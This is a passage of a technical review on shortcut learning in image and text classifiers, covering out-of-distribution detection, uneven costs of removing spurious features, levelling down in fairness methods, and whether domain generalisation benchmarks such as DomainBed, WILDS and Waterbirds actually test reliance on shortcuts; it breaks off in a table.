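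A test on language is less convincing. A model trained on MultiNLI classified more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so a model that generalises should classify them as familiar.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** trains a model to be unsure about a set of OOD examples. It improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy on familiar classes in altered images by over 10%.
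- **An extra "unknown" class** worked only for inputs like its training examples. A model that learned keyboards, porcupines and an unknown class of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Larger models and more pretraining data** helped slowly. With the largest version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

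Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD depend on p(x | OOD)/p(x), so detection also requires information about the OOD inputs. In a one-dimensional example, familiar data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A detector that uses the correct density of the familiar data has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also flags familiar points far below zero. A model that wrongly places the familiar mean far below zero reaches 92.1%, because it flags only high values.

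The same effect appeared in real features. When Li and colleagues moved the Mahalanobis method's covariance towards the identity matrix, making it less accurate, detection on ImageNet steadily improved. With the identity matrix, the method measures Euclidean distance to the class averages, much like the first stage of SPROD. Part of SPROD's advantage over the Mahalanobis score may therefore be unrelated to shortcuts.

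### How far removing shortcuts meets the objection

Removing shortcuts partly closes the gap that Li and colleagues describe, and helps most with irrelevant features. Someone who expects unfamiliar objects in familiar settings can train the network to ignore the background, since it can't help to detect those objects. This supplies some of the missing knowledge about OOD inputs, but only if the expectation is right. If the OOD input is a cat indoors, for example, the setting may be the best clue for detecting it.

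Training against a shortcut may sometimes worsen detection. When Zhang and Ranganath used blue digits as OOD inputs for a model trained on red and green ones with a 70% match, the penalty lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 99.5% to 65.0%, with large differences between runs. They suggest that the penalty had removed useful information about colour. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the penalty did not worsen detection of street numbers.

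Removing a shortcut can't supply features that the network never learned, such as those that separate cats from dogs in the experiment above. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found that OOD images tend to activate the features typical of the class they are mistaken for. For example, nature photographs that a model classified as plant pots strongly activated the features of plant pots but barely activated those of rosehips. This fits the objection, but a plant is also a likely shortcut for recognising a pot, so the example doesn't show which kind of feature caused the error.

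Uncertainty about familiar inputs is another problem, and removing shortcuts may only reduce it. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models trained with some wrong labels and found that familiar inputs the models misclassified with low confidence got similar scores to OOD inputs. Reweighting could help if the misclassified images show waterbirds on land, but not if they are blurred or show two kinds of bird.

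*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, and found that a network's accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict detection performance.

Some apparent failures may come from flaws in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also finds that detectors fall well short of an oracle, but reports that one widely used test included a training class among its supposedly unseen inputs. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

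## Experiments on what removing a shortcut costs

In one of Zhang and Ranganath's tests, penalising colour information made blue digits much harder to detect, and in tests by Parikh and colleagues, making features independent of sex worsened calibration. Khani and Liang (2020) found in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that dropping a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly and remain fully available. Dropping the feature also harmed some groups while helping others.

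### Accuracy losses that fall unevenly

Suppose an outcome depends on three core features, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and a spurious feature also depends on them, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The training set has a single example, z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Training picks the linear rule that fits this example with the smallest sum of squared weights.

- Without s, the rule is 2z₁, and the sum is 4.
- With s, the rule is z₁ + s, and the sum is 2. Written in core features alone, it equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

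The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃, so the rule without s gives both a weight of zero. The rule with s happens to get z₂ exactly right and z₃ badly wrong, which matters for new cases:

| Core features | True value | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. Removal can still do either when the data are balanced. Khani and Liang proved that for almost any set of values of s and y, even when the two are unrelated, some inputs make removal harmful and others make it helpful.

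They found the same unevenness in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with or without an extra input for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
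| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the shortcut clearly improved worst-group accuracy, but accuracy fell in groups that make up two thirds of the people. Average accuracy changed by only one point, even though accuracy for people wearing both fell by almost 11 points.

In another test, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms in online comments with a placeholder before training a toxicity classifier. Accuracy on harmless comments containing the word "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. They also found biased labels in this dataset, so wrong labels may explain part of the fall.

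In a test with pairs of digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which fits the explanation that removing the shortcut lowers accuracy because data is limited. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more CelebA photographs, then trained a model without that feature on all the data. Its accuracy was 83.2% overall and 58.7% for people wearing only earrings. It therefore regained most of the lost average accuracy and kept almost all of the gain for the smallest group.

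Erasing a cue from the image itself similarly lowers accuracy on images where the cue helps. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds images given to trained networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. They got better results by instead replacing the network's internal representation of the background, at a layer chosen separately for each image. Accuracy was then 93.8% for the worst group and 97.2% for birds with matching backgrounds. This second method requires a mask showing where the cue is.

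### Replacing one shortcut with another

If a model has two shortcuts available, suppressing one can make it rely more on the other. Khani and Liang's arithmetic shows why. Suppose the only training example has z₁ = s₁ = s₂ = 1 and y = 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 on each of the three features. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ both rise to 1, so the model relies on s₁ 50% more.

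Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study this effect in image networks. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or rural background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. For each type of car, *GRIT* (2025) reports 3,610 images where both cues match, 190 where only the object matches, 190 where only the background matches, and 10 where neither does.

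The table shows accuracy on data like the training set, then how many percentage points it falls when one or both cues are unusual. "Passes" is the number of times the first model goes through the data. The method uses this model's errors.

| Method | Accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
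| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With background labels alone, Group DRO greatly reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the accuracy drop for unusual objects. Object labels had the opposite effect. Every method in the table still did better than ERM when both cues were misleading, so one shortcut only partly replaced the other.

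Group subsampling shows how this can happen. Given only background labels, it keeps 200 images for each combination of car and background, or 800 of the 8,000. The background no longer predicts the type of car, but the object still matches the type of car in about 95% of the remaining images, and the network has far fewer cars to learn from. The drop in accuracy for unusual objects grew to 36.4 points. Subsampling with labels for both cues breaks both correlations but leaves only 80 images, and accuracy on data like the training set fell to 71.1%.

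Just Train Twice and EIIL try to infer the groups from a model's errors, but the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass of ordinary training, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. The errors after one pass are therefore mostly on images where the background shortcut gives the wrong answer, so correcting them leaves the object shortcut in place. When the methods used the errors made after two passes, they corrected the object shortcut but increased reliance on the background.

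Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, largely avoided the problem. It trains several final layers on shared features, each with images altered to disrupt one cue. It also learns how much weight to give each layer for a new image. The method doesn't need a label for every image, but the user must know which cues to alter.

Later methods have also improved worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which is the lowest accuracy in any of the eight groups. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0%, compared with 28.4% for ERM. Accuracy this high in every group rules out severe substitution between the two known cues. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 71.6% without group labels in training or validation. Neither figure shows whether the models rely on a third cue.

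Evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many training images of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A model trained to rely less on texture seemed to rely more on the watermark, because adding it raised that model's accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for the standard model. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. Most of the other increases they report on ImageNet are also small.

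### Closing gaps by making people worse off

Levelling down means making a better-off group worse off to reduce inequality, without benefiting anyone. Fairness measures that compare groups can improve when this happens, because they depend only on the gap between the groups. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of positive cases in one group and 70% in another. Replacing half its predictions with coin flips lowers these figures to 70% and 60%, which halves the gap but makes both groups worse off.

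*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in CelebA classifiers that predicted attributes such as glasses or a smile. It compared people labelled male with everyone else, regardless of whether they had the attribute. The table gives percentages before and after each intervention, averaged over 13 attributes. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

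| Method | Accuracy, worse-off group | True-positive rate, better-off group | True-positive rate, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Domain-independent training | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 → 88.1 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 |
| Penalty on the gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| FairMixup | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 |

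All five methods lowered accuracy for both groups. The last two are the clearest cases of levelling down. FairMixup, for example, reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 8.0 to 3.6 points, but the classifier then missed more than half the positive cases in each group.

The other results are more mixed than Zietlow and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final classifier, increased the number of positive cases found in both groups. Reweighting increased it in the worse-off group but reduced it in the other. The accuracy losses are small, at about half a point, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

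In their explanation, a constraint on the training data has little to correct once a large network fits the data almost perfectly. The same problem weakened Group DRO. The gap on new images comes from how well the network generalises to each group, and anything that harms generalisation for everyone can shrink the gap.

They recommend judging a model by its worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. Their method generates synthetic images instead. It raised the worse-off group's accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.4%, while that group's true-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 59.8%. The method helped more when they defined four groups by sex and the correct answer. With the full training set, the worst group's accuracy then rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

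*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why levelling down also occurs in simpler models. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires groups to have equal true-positive rates but doesn't specify how high those rates should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least sure about, which raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other.

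Their example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it finds 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients, and that flagging more uncertain cases raises the rate for Black patients to 80%. Lowering the rate for white patients to 80% would then make the two rates equal, but the system would miss another 100 cancers for every 1,000 white patients who develop the disease, without finding any more among Black patients.

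Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on standard examples. The toolkits achieved parity by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and lowering the advantaged group's. The researchers acknowledge that this alone doesn't prove levelling down, because lowering one rate might have been necessary to raise the other. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell who gained or lost.

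One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. This suits screening, where the system can flag more people if more scans are done. It is harder to apply when the number of positive decisions is fixed, as with a limited number of loans, because approving more people in one group then means approving fewer in another. Even a genuine improvement in fairness may disappear when a model is used at a new hospital.

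### Keeping unstable features and relearning their meaning

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argued against discarding unstable features, because a feature whose relation to the label changes between domains may still be very informative within each one. They proposed using a model's stable features to make provisional predictions in a new domain, then using those predictions to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there.

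Colored MNIST shows how this can work without any labels from the new domain. Shape agrees with the label with probability a = 0.75 in every domain, while colour agrees with it with an unknown probability c. If their errors are independent, shape and colour give the same answer with probability

m = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c), so c = (m − (1 − a))/(2a − 1).

Measuring m requires only unlabelled images. In the test domain m is 30%, which gives c = (0.30 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.10. Colour therefore predicts the wrong label 90% of the time, so reversing its prediction gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape alone.

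The calculation requires a stable feature, and identifying one usually takes training domains in which the other features behave differently. The stable feature must predict better than chance, and its accuracy must stay the same in the new domain. Estimating m also requires enough unlabelled examples from that domain.

The assumption of independent errors is probably the hardest to check. Suppose that colour matches the class that the shape suggests 75% of the time, whether or not the shape is misleading. Then m is 75% and the formula gives c = 1, which would mean that colour always agrees with the label, but it agrees only 62.5% of the time. Adapting to colour would make the model worse than using shape alone.

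Relearning a feature is also meant to raise average accuracy, which may not be what fairness requires. In the test domain, the rule that reverses colour is wrong on every image in the 10% where colour matches the label, whereas predicting from shape is right 75% of the time in every group. If the unstable feature is a person's sex or race, the law may forbid using it, however informative it is.

### Audits for several shortcuts

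Removing a shortcut or adapting to it requires knowing that it exists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, an audit that can locate cues people can't see, such as signs of sex in a brain scan. It compares three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on data balanced by an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. For each model, a heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, and OSCAR ranks the regions by importance.

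OSCAR takes the rankings from the audited and attribute models, subtracts whatever a linear regression on the balanced model's ranking can predict, and measures the correlation between the remainders. A high correlation means that the audited model emphasises the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task explains. The audit tests for reliance on one named attribute at a time and averages over the whole dataset, so it can miss a cue that appears in different places in different images.

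Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, kept a separate map for each image and sorted the maps into recurring patterns. Across five datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and chest X-rays, several patterns could coexist in one dataset, with different error rates. An auditor can use these patterns to find images that the model is more likely to misclassify. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced differences between groups.

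The method finds several forms of a known shortcut, but it needs labels for the attribute, so it doesn't find shortcuts nobody has identified. It may even hide them. For example, if the balanced model and the audited model both use a hospital token, the regression treats the token as part of the task and subtracts it.

Heat maps are also limited because a cue's effect can spread beyond its original location in a network. Wang and Lu replaced the network's representation of a cue at successive layers, but only at that location. In 86% to 93% of cases on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the replacement undid the cue's effect in earlier layers but stopped doing so later, typically about 60% of the way through the network. Their method also requires the user to specify the cue.

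The ImageNet watermark, by contrast, was a new discovery. ResNet-50 was 48% accurate on cartons, compared with 76% overall, because none of the carton images in the validation set had the watermark. Heat maps of the training images highlighted the watermark, but a person still had to recognise that it was irrelevant to whether something is a carton.

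## Re-examinations of domain generalisation benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight domain generalisation methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. This is surprising if shortcuts cause failures in new domains, because training that removes them should then beat ERM there.

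### The DomainBed comparison

Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so a method could look good just because its inventors had tuned it more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed, DomainBed, that standardises all three. It tests each method on each domain in turn, after training on all the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

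Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic. Rotated MNIST shows digits at six angles. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and Terra Incognita has pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in several visual styles.

A user must choose among the 20 settings without seeing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for this choice, and they compared three rules:

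- Training-domain validation picks the model that does best on held-out data from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds back each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the domains held back, and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid benchmark, because a real user has no such data.

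The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, and MMD is the distribution-matching penalty described earlier.

| Method | Average, training-domain validation | Average, leave-one-domain-out | Average, test-domain validation | Colored MNIST, training-domain validation | Colored MNIST, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
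| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| Conditional adversarial | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |

ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets they compared, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, strong image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning.

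Under test-domain validation, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST but averaged 1.8 points lower on the other six datasets, so their averages over all seven are nearly equal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven in which the domain affects how images relate to labels.

IRM's advantage disappears under training-domain validation because this validation can favour models that rely on colour. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. When the 10% domain is the test domain, colour predicts 85% of the training labels and shape only 75%. Held-out data from the training domains have the same proportions, so models that rely on colour also do better in validation, but they score about 10% in the test domain. When either of the other domains is the test domain, colour agrees with at most half of the training labels,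 so even ERM should learn shape and score about 75%. The average over the three test domains would then be about 53%, close to the 52% or so that every method scored.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes some of the low scores in DomainBed to shortcuts in the validation data. The methods for protecting unlabelled groups had a similar problem, since they needed group-labelled validation data. Even group-labelled data can mislead if there is very little of it. In most of the tests in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, each minority group had only two validation images. A poor model could classify both correctly by chance, and on one version of CelebA, selecting by validation score led to the wrong setting.

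*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also points out that the usual definition of the task ignores pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components, because a single accuracy figure does not show why a method failed.

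### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source with its accuracy on shifted data. Models that were more accurate on the held-out data were also more accurate on the shifted data, and the relationship was often almost exactly linear.

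The line is straight only on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new sites, it explained 88.1% for pretrained models and 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

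Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data kept it on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. This suggests that the way to do better on new data is to do better on familiar data, although models were often much less accurate on shifted data than on familiar data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write that researchers have often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon. Colored MNIST illustrates the reasoning. Suppose models differ only in the share q of images for which they follow colour instead of shape. Let c be how often colour agrees with the label in the new domain. With the usual training domains,

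familiar accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10q

shifted accuracy = 0.75 + (c − 0.75)q.

If c is 0.10, a model loses 6.5 points of accuracy in the new domain for each point of familiar accuracy it gains from colour, so the line slopes downwards. The line slopes upwards if c is 0.80, because the model then gains half a point in the new domain for each of those points.

Models can therefore rely heavily on shortcuts and still produce an upward line, as long as the shortcuts work in the new domain. Real models also differ in how well they recognise shapes. Better shape recognition raises both accuracies, so these differences can produce an upward line even where colour does harm.

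Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

### Cases where better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse at the new hospital.

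Accuracy on familiar data varied so little among these models that the pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The resulting models varied much more in accuracy on familiar data. As that accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital clearly fell, often after an initial rise.

To find out why earlier studies had missed this, they plotted their ordinary models again, keeping only those trained for ten passes and combining all ten networks in one graph. The decline disappeared, and the models formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on shifted data. A study that tunes every model for the highest accuracy on familiar data would include only this narrow slice. Training-domain validation in DomainBed also selects for accuracy on familiar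 data, so it would discard any model that is less accurate there but more accurate elsewhere.

Teney and colleagues found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance were inversely related on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, and on a dataset of research papers whose topics change over time, ordinary training methods were enough to reveal the trade-off. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. Their results show that the two kinds of performance do not always improve together, but do not establish that they rarely do.

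A correlation can do harm without reversing, as a small regression shows. Let the outcome be y = x + ε, where x is the core feature and ε is noise with variance 1. A spurious feature s equals y plus separate noise, also with variance 1 in the familiar domain. The best linear rule there is ½x + ½s, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a rule that uses x alone. If the noise in s has variance v in a new domain, the error of the same rule becomes

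¼ + v/4.

The rule is worse than using x alone once v exceeds 3. At v = 9, its error is 2.5. The feature s still rises and falls with y, but much less reliably than it did in the training data.

Teney and colleagues prove a theorem about linear models of this kind. As stated in their main text, it uses the best weights for each domain separately, so an extra feature can never increase the error. The trade-off arises when a model fitted in one domain is used in another.

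### When a benchmark tests for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most domain generalisation benchmarks never change a correlation in a way that hurts a model relying on it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses every feature that predicts the label. If all those features still help in the test domain, ERM should outperform a method that discards some of them. They call such benchmarks misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

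*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives the condition for a valid test in words. The spurious correlation must either reverse in the shifted data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. This means c must fall below 0.75 in the colour example, and v must rise above 3 in the regression. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds.

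Many benchmarks change only the style of the images. In PACS, for example, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must classify sketches. The model may fail because it has seldom seen bare outlines, but the sketch style is not evidence for "dog" over "guitar", so this is not a reversed correlation. In a reversed correlation, the model has seen the attribute values in training, but their link to the label has changed.

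Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical example of a harmful spurious correlation. In a set of chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A test set from another hospital would reveal this only if it contained enough untreated patients, because tubes and collapsed lungs might be correlated there too.

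A benchmark classed as domain shift may also involve spurious correlations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, as in CelebA, from domain shift, as in Camelyon17, where the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. It points out that features such as staining artefacts may also stop predicting the label at the fourth hospital.

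Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arose in real applications. Most showed accuracy on the line and so failed to test whether models rely on shortcuts. The table sorts datasets by this criterion, using correlations from several studies between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. A correlation of 1 means that the accuracies fall exactly on an upward-sloping line on the probit scale.

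| Dataset | Shifted data | Relation between the two accuracies | Valid test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | sketches | 0.81 (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) | no |
| Terra Incognita | a new camera location | 0.89 (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) | no |
| Chest X-rays | a new hospital system | 0.85 (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) | no |
| CivilComments | comments about other identity groups | 0.98 (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) | no, as a whole |
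| FMoW | satellite images from later years | close upward line (Miller and colleagues) | no |
| Camelyon17 | a new hospital | 0.99 or 0.80, depending on the hospital (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues); no clear line (Miller and colleagues); inverse among similar models (Teney and colleagues) | disputed |
| Waterbirds | birds on unusual backgrounds | inverse (Teney and colleagues) | yes |
| Colored MNIST | colours reversed | colour predicts the wrong label by design | yes |

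The disagreement over Camelyon17 probably comes from the choice of models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues pooled 944 models of very different quality, and a few very weak models can create a strong correlation. For the hospital with a correlation of 0.80, the rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is only 0.48.

The criterion works better for ruling benchmarks out than for approving them. If a valid benchmark never shows accuracy on the line, a benchmark that shows it is invalid, but one that doesn't show it is not necessarily valid. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, and that larger datasets may not help. A shift so severe that every model fails would also remove the correlation, without revealing anything about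 shortcuts.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If a model will mostly be used on data where the training correlations still hold, a benchmark with accuracy on the line may represent that use well, and ERM is then a sensible choice.

*NICO++* (2023) compares benchmarks by how much the images change between domains and how much the relation between image and label changes. It presents the large change in its own images and the small change in that relation as strengths. A dataset can meet this standard and still test whether a model relies on shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every domain, so the relation between the whole image and the label stays the same while the relation between background and label changes.

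The distinction matters when estimating a model's accuracy in a new domain without collecting labels there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for doing this and found that they fail when the data contain groups with a strong spurious correlation. The methods did not fail in this way when the benchmark divided PACS by class, which creates subgroups without such a correlation. In that test, the predicted and true rankings of models had a correlation between 0.64 and 0.79, averaged over five methods.

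### Harmful subsets inside ordinary benchmarks

A benchmark that fails the criterion as a whole may still contain examples on which shortcuts do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find these examples. It requires no group or attribute labels, only a record of which models classified which examples correctly.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the familiar domains, and measure the familiar accuracy of each.
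2. Record, for each model and each example in the shifted test set, whether the model was right.
3. Give each example a selection weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size.

With s for the weights, S for the chosen size and λ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

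minimise over s: corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The table shows the largest subsets they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation in the same subset.

| Dataset | Test examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
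| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

The abstract mentions subsets of more than half the test set, but only the chest X-rays have one. On PACS, the largest inverse subset was 250 sketches, or 6%.

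Choosing examples by their outcomes could itself create the pattern, because with enough examples, the better models will get some wrong by chance. To check this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected examples using 60% of the models, tuned the selection on another 20% and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. A pattern produced by chance in one set of models would not carry over to others. The negative correlations did carry over, though they were weaker when the models used for selection and testing had different architectures. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set.

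Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether OODSelect simply picks hard examples. The examples that most models misclassified usually had a correlation near zero, because every model failed on them. Hospital 5 of Camelyon17 is an exception. Its 2,500 hardest examples had a rank correlation of −0.74, while the OODSelect subset of the same size had one of 0.26. They write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlations for this hospital are positive at most subset sizes. The result for this hospital may depend on a few unusual models.

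Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a two-class task where every label is wrong, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly will agree with only 10% of the labels, so better models score worse. New models would show the same pattern. However, vision-language models that had received no training on these datasets showed positive correlations on the selected subsets (0.94 for chest X-rays), which is evidence against this explanation. If most of the labels that drive the pattern were wrong, better models of this kind should have scored worse too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as robustness, because both sets of data may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or equally familiar if the images were in their training data.

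The sizes of the subsets need more caution than their existence. Examples that every model gets right add the same amount to each model's score, so they barely change the correlation. OODSelect can therefore enlarge a subset with them. Suppose a test set has 100 examples:

| Examples | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
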